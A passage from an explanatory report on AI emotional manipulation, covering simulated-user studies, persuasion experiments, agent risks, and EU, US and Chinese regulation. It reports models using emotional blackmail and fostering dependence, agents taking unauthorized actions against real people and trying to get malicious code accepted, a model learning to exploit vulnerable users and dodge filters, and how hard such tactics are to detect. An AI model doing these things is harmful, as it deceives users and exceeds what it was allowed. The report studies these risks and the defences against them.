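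A correlation of 0.46 would still make a useful proxy for selecting replies. By the calculation used earlier for frightening faces, picking the best of ten candidates would gain about 0.7 standard deviations. But the predictors could read how the person had answered, which a manipulator choosing a reply cannot do. They also compared conversations between different people on different subjects, which is easier than telling apart ten possible replies to one person.

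### Simulated users in CogManip

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied how manipulation develops over a conversation with simulated users. GPT-4o played a person with a given personality and weaknesses. Each of 13 models played the assistant in 1,000 four-turn conversations on subjects such as shopping, life plans and emotional support. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the assistant from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulative strategies, based on its replies and written reasoning.

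Strategies that obscured or reframed the issue came early, invented facts and false authority came in the middle, and emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence came towards the end. Yue and colleagues see this as a staged process in which a model first controls how the user understands the problem and then applies emotional pressure. The conversations had only four turns, so "late" means the third or fourth reply, and the pattern is weak evidence about an assistant that someone has used for a year.

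Emotional blackmail was also the tactic most closely linked to a loss of independent judgment in the simulated user (a correlation of −0.81). In DeepMind's experiments, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in real people. The results may differ because the two studies measured different things, or because one used simulated users. The same judge scored both the manipulation and the simulated user's resistance, so a conversation that looked sinister could easily have scored badly on both. Akbulut and colleagues also ran conversations with simulated users, and the model told to manipulate used cues in 64.5% of its responses to them, about twice the rate with people.

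CogManip is more useful for comparing how models behave. Four of the five models that ranked highest on a public leaderboard of general ability also had the highest manipulation scores. The fifth, GPT-5.4, scored much lower, and instructing it to push users towards an outcome did not reduce the simulated user's resistance. More capable models may therefore be more inclined to manipulate, but a developer's training seems able to prevent much of it.

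### The case for expecting more from capable assistants

In nearly all of these experiments, each person talked to the chatbot once. Personal agents are much more closely involved in people's lives. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) describes OpenAI's Dots, which can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

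The worry makes sense even if these products are not manipulative. An assistant that remembers months of conversation, knows a person's circumstances and learns from millions of others could, in principle, find out what moves that person and use it at the right moment. The evidence for each part of this argument is uneven.

Personal information has so far added little to persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments or to the predictions in Shen and colleagues' study. But those chatbots had only questionnaire answers, while an assistant with access to someone's email might know that they lost their job this morning. This would plausibly help a manipulator more than a personality score does, but that is an extrapolation.

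Hackenburg and colleagues found that, within one sitting, conversations persuade more than single messages. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested whether the effect keeps growing over months by randomly assigning 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One version covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. It moved attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation at the end of the eight weeks moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points.

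This is the best evidence against the idea that small nudges build up. With about a thousand people in each group, the small effect could even be due to chance. But the chatbot had to wait for an economic policy to come up, which may not happen often when people are asking for recipes and help with emails. An assistant that raised the subject itself would have more chances to persuade people, and so would one designed to influence what they buy. The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of memory, which would require comparing the same persuasive assistant with and without it.

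An agent that can spend a user's money does not always have to persuade the user. It could book the hotel that pays its maker a commission. Some evidence suggests that agents will try to influence other people in order to complete a task. In August, the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents had taken unauthorized action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. The institute, a British government body, had given them internet access and switched off some safety filters. One model tried to persuade the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code, according to the institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). This does not show that an assistant would treat its own user that way. DeepMind plans to study how audio, video, images and the ability to act affect manipulation.

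Meta's trial with hearts and Chai's with replies that kept people talking showed that feedback from millions of people changes how chatbots behave. Neither showed that the training made the chatbots better at manipulating beliefs. The clearest case of a model learning to exploit susceptible people is the experiment by Williams and colleagues, which used simulated users.

Even a small effect could matter when an assistant has many users. If an assistant with 10 million users changed the answers of one in a hundred of them on some question, as Kalla's estimate would suggest, it would change 100,000 answers. Human campaigners partly cancel one another out, whereas every copy of an assistant could push users the same way. This calculation assumes that the small effect is real and that the assistant would try to persuade users, either because the company intends it or because of the model's own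 tendencies.

### People may adapt, or not care

Several writers doubt that AI's persuasiveness in experiments predicts much influence outside them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to such persuasive AI, its effects should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks AI probably does not yet beat professionals outside the lab, but stresses how hard this is to measure. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, expects it will be difficult to turn this ability into real influence.

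The lack of visible effects is reasonable evidence against large effects, but weaker evidence against hidden influence, which is designed to be hard to notice. The AI Security Institute lists reports of extremist groups using AI to recruit and of covert influence campaigns using it to write in many languages, though these reports don't establish that the attempts worked.

People may also like an adviser's arguments without acting on them. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot, with another person or not at all. They found the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the groups. In the petition experiments, by contrast, chatbots did get people to sign. This may be because an adviser with no goal has less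 reason to press for action.

Distrust protects people less reliably than it might seem to. The AI in the election experiments persuaded voters even though they knew it would try. In Costello and colleagues' experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, people reported more trust in AI afterwards if their chatbot had argued for the theory than if it had argued against it.

Explaining the tactics seems to work better than a general warning. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some saw each manipulative tactic named on screen as it appeared, with an explanation of what the chatbot might gain. Their beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's objective, compared with 15.3 for the others. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*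 (2026) suggests that brief teaching beforehand can also help.

Some participants may have reported less change because they had just read on the screen that they were being manipulated and would have been embarrassed to admit that it had worked. Every chatbot in the experiment was also manipulative, so a user who rejected everything the chatbot wrote would have done well. A real assistant gives mostly honest advice, which people would miss if they reacted the same way.

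## Laws and safeguards against emotional manipulation

Warnings like those in the DISARM experiment leave users to protect themselves. Lawmakers in Europe, the United States and China have instead placed duties on companies, but they disagree about what to regulate.

### The European ban

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that both bans apply only if the system materially distorts behaviour, or is meant to, in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company can therefore break the rules without intending to distort anyone's behaviour.

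If a companion app responds to a user's goodbye with a message saying that it needs them, a regulator would have to establish four things to apply the first ban.

1. The app used a prohibited technique. The plea is not subliminal, because the user can read it. It could be deceptive, since the company has no good evidence that its chatbot needs anyone. It could also be purposefully manipulative, which is easiest to argue if the company wrote the line or trained the model to prolong conversations.
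2. The plea impaired the user's ability to make an informed decision. In the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, most people who kept talking simply repeated that they were leaving, which suggests that they knew what they wanted.
3. The user did something they would not otherwise have done. In the same experiment, this reply kept people about 26 seconds longer than a neutral farewell did.
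4. Significant harm was reasonably likely. Twenty-six seconds is not significant harm, so the regulator would need evidence of something that builds up, such as months of lost sleep or neglected friendships.

One guilt-inducing farewell to an adult is therefore probably legal under Article 5. The second ban might be easier to apply if the user were a lonely 14-year-old, because the regulator could show that the app exploited the child's age instead of proving a manipulative technique. The regulator would still have to show that significant harm was likely.

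The European Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025. According to Freshfields, the guidelines call for case-by-case assessment. They are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover (Compliance Kit's *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)*).

A separate ban covers AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. According to Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines*, a call centre may use voice analysis to detect angry customers but not to track its employees' emotions, and checking on staff well-being does not count as a medical reason. The ban covers detecting emotions, not provoking them. It applies only to biometric data such as faces and voices, so it does not cover a chatbot that infers sadness from typed words.

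### New York and California

New York's law on AI companions took effect on November 5, 2025. New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice that the user is not talking to a human. The notice must appear at the start of a conversation (at most once a day) and at least every three hours after that. Companies must also refer users who show signs of suicidal thoughts to crisis services. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but users cannot sue under the law, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

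The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires a company to disclose that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human, and to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. Every three hours, the chatbot must remind users the company knows are minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

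Such notices probably do little against emotional appeals, since users of companion apps generally know that they are talking to a machine.

An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more, according to the California Assembly's *SB 243*. The enacted law contains neither requirement.

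California returned to the subject with SB 1119, which the governor signed on September 10, 2026. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. OpenAI supported it, Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports. From July 1, 2027, companies that admit users under 18 must take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from doing the following to them, among other things (GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026)):

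- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- claiming to be conscious or to feel emotion
- expressing romantic interest
- encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support
- asking for purchases to keep the relationship going
- using excessive praise or flattery.

By default, children also get no push notifications and can chat for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day. Companies must either determine users' ages or apply these protections to everyone. They must also assess risks to children before releasing a new chatbot and undergo independent audits.

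SB 1119 removes SB 243's special protections for minors, including the three-hour reminders. That change has no delayed start date, and most California laws take effect on January 1 of the following year. The reminders may therefore end six months before the new rules begin.

A June 2026 draft defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires with the main purpose or effect of optimizing engagement (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026). The final law instead refers to flattery that is disproportionate to the context. An auditor can check this more easily, by reading conversations without knowing what the company rewarded in training. But a company could still train its chatbot to maximize return visits as long as the chatbot avoids the listed behaviour. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, filtering out harmful conversations sometimes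 led the model to earn the same reward in a subtler way. The time limits may help more, since there is little to gain from prolonging a conversation that is about to be cut off.

### China's rules on emotional interaction

China's rules for human-like AI services took effect on July 15, 2026. They apply to services that imitate a personality and provide ongoing emotional interaction, but not to customer service, work assistants or educational tools. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the main duties.

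Providers may not cater to users excessively, induce emotional dependence, or use emotional manipulation to lead people into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. They may not design a service to replace real social contact or induce addiction. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and must not continue the conversation to keep them there. The guilt-inducing farewell is probably legal in Europe but seems to break this rule, even if the user leaves after a few seconds and suffers no harm.

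Minors may not have virtual partners or family members. Providers must assess safety before launch and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

The fines are small, with a maximum of 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) in serious cases and 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers life or health and causes harm. The authorities' power to order a service to close is probably a stronger deterrent. The rules also have political aims. The article that bans emotional manipulation also bans content that violates "socialist core values".

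The table compares what each law regulates.

| Law | Status | Disclosure | Design and behaviour | Optimization target | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 5 bans on manipulation and exploitation | In force | No | Manipulative techniques and exploitation of vulnerability | No | Distorted behaviour and likely significant harm |
| New York | In force | Yes, for all users | Response to suicidal thoughts | No | No |
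| California, SB 243 | In force | Yes | Self-harm protocol; sexual content for minors | No | Injury, for private lawsuits |
| California, SB 1119 | Signed; main duties start July 2027 | Yes, for children | Time limits, memory, flattery, emotional reliance | No | Risk assessment for harm to children |
| China | In force | Yes | Exit, reminders, protection of minors | Partly: no designing for addiction | Dependence and harmful decisions |

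In *价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Embedded values and procedural defence"), 辛 (2026) compares a draft of China's rules with the earlier American laws. 辛 argues that the American approach lets users decide what kind of relationship to have with a chatbot and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while the Chinese approach builds social values into the design. SB 1119 weakens this contrast for children, but these state laws still give American adults little beyond notices and crisis referrals.

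### What developers promise

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for severe risks. The framework's threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. The company judges how close a model is to this threshold partly through experiments with human participants. An app that makes people feel guilty for leaving would fall far short, even with millions of users.

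In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework and left it to its usage policies and rules for model behavior. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models and told its models to support users' relationships with other people. The tests score the model's replies to difficult conversations, so they do not measure whether users become dependent over several months.

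Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows Claude to appeal to someone's emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and prohibits it from exploiting psychological weaknesses. It also treats Claude's reluctance to disclose an attempt at influence as a warning sign. The constitution's test for reliance on Claude is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. A chatbot can rarely know this, so the rule depends heavily on the model's judgment.

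### Showing people the tactics

DISARM, published in October 2026, is the most direct test so far of a defence that works during a conversation. Smith and colleagues found that its warnings made people less susceptible to manipulation, reducing belief change by 12 points (plausible range 8 to 16), but also lowered their trust in the chatbot.

The warnings lowered people's ratings of how ethical the chatbot was by 0.85 standard deviations, and their intention to act on its advice by a smaller 0.52. The experiment did not measure what people did afterwards.

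In the group that received warnings, only 4.6% of messages confronted the chatbot about its motives, and about 40% showed no resistance. The 40% figure probably overstates how passive people were after being warned, because each person sent about eight messages and the first three came before any warning. Participants had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment could not show whether warnings make people leave.

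The larger obstacle is detecting manipulation. DISARM identified the chatbot's tactics from the plans the chatbot wrote before each reply, but a company that wanted to manipulate its users would have no reason to share such plans. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the text of the replies alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies, and their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. An AI classifier's agreement with them was at most 0.11. Regulators and auditors will probably also struggle to tell which tactic a reply contains.

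### Horror films, charity appeals and health warnings

Part of the difficulty is that deliberately provoking an emotion is often acceptable. A horror film is supposed to frighten people, and a charity may reasonably try to make them feel pity. There are at least four ways to distinguish such cases from manipulation.

Consent explains why horror films are acceptable, since people buy tickets to be frightened. It also partly explains why it is wrong for a chatbot to make a user feel guilty for saying goodbye. The user agreed to a friendly conversation, and saying goodbye ends that agreement. But nobody consents to a shocking advert about drink-driving, and few people think that makes such adverts wrong.

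A second test is concealment. Smith and colleagues define AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them. That definition fits a financial adviser with a secret commission. A companion that begs a user to stay does so openly, though it may hide that the company earns more when people stay. Concealment can at least be tested by revealing the tactic and measuring how much of its effect remains. In the DISARM experiment, about a fifth of the shift in belief remained.

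A third test is whether the emotional appeal serves the user's interests. Fear of a disease can lead someone to see a doctor, and a therapist may ask a patient to face a frightening memory because this should help them recover. But charity appeals may fail this test because they mainly benefit other people, and a chatbot that lied to a smoker for the smoker's own good would pass it.

The last test is whether the message is true and the emotion fits the facts. The philosopher Robert Noggle argued in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) that manipulators try to move people's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what they themselves consider appropriate. On this view, a doctor who exaggerates a danger to sell a treatment is manipulating the patient, but one who frightens a patient about a real danger is not. The test works well for charity appeals and health warnings. It also counts against a chatbot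 that claims to be hurt, if its maker does not believe the claim. But true statements can mislead when a speaker omits context, as Costello and colleagues found with conspiracy theories, and a horror film does not have to be true to be acceptable.

| Case | Consent | Aim is open | Serves the person | True and proportionate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horror film | Yes | Yes | Usually | Not applicable |
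| Charity appeal | Usually not | Yes | Mainly serves others | Depends on the appeal |
| Therapy | Yes | Usually | Should do | Should be |
| Health warning | Usually not | Yes | Should do | Should be |
| Companion's plea to stay | To the friendship, not the plea | Often not | Rarely | Doubtful |

No single test gives the right answer in every case. For an assistant that gives advice, telling the truth and disclosing its aim seem most important, because the user relies on it for facts and cannot easily see whom it serves. Consent, including the freedom to withdraw it, matters more in fiction and role-play.

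A chatbot's plea to stay is sometimes justified. If a user's goodbye suggests that they are about to kill themselves, the chatbot should try to keep them talking while it directs them to help. China's rules require services to let people leave promptly, but also to intervene when a user's life is in danger. A filter that checks only wording would make mistakes, because "please don't go yet" could be manipulative in one conversation and appropriate in another.
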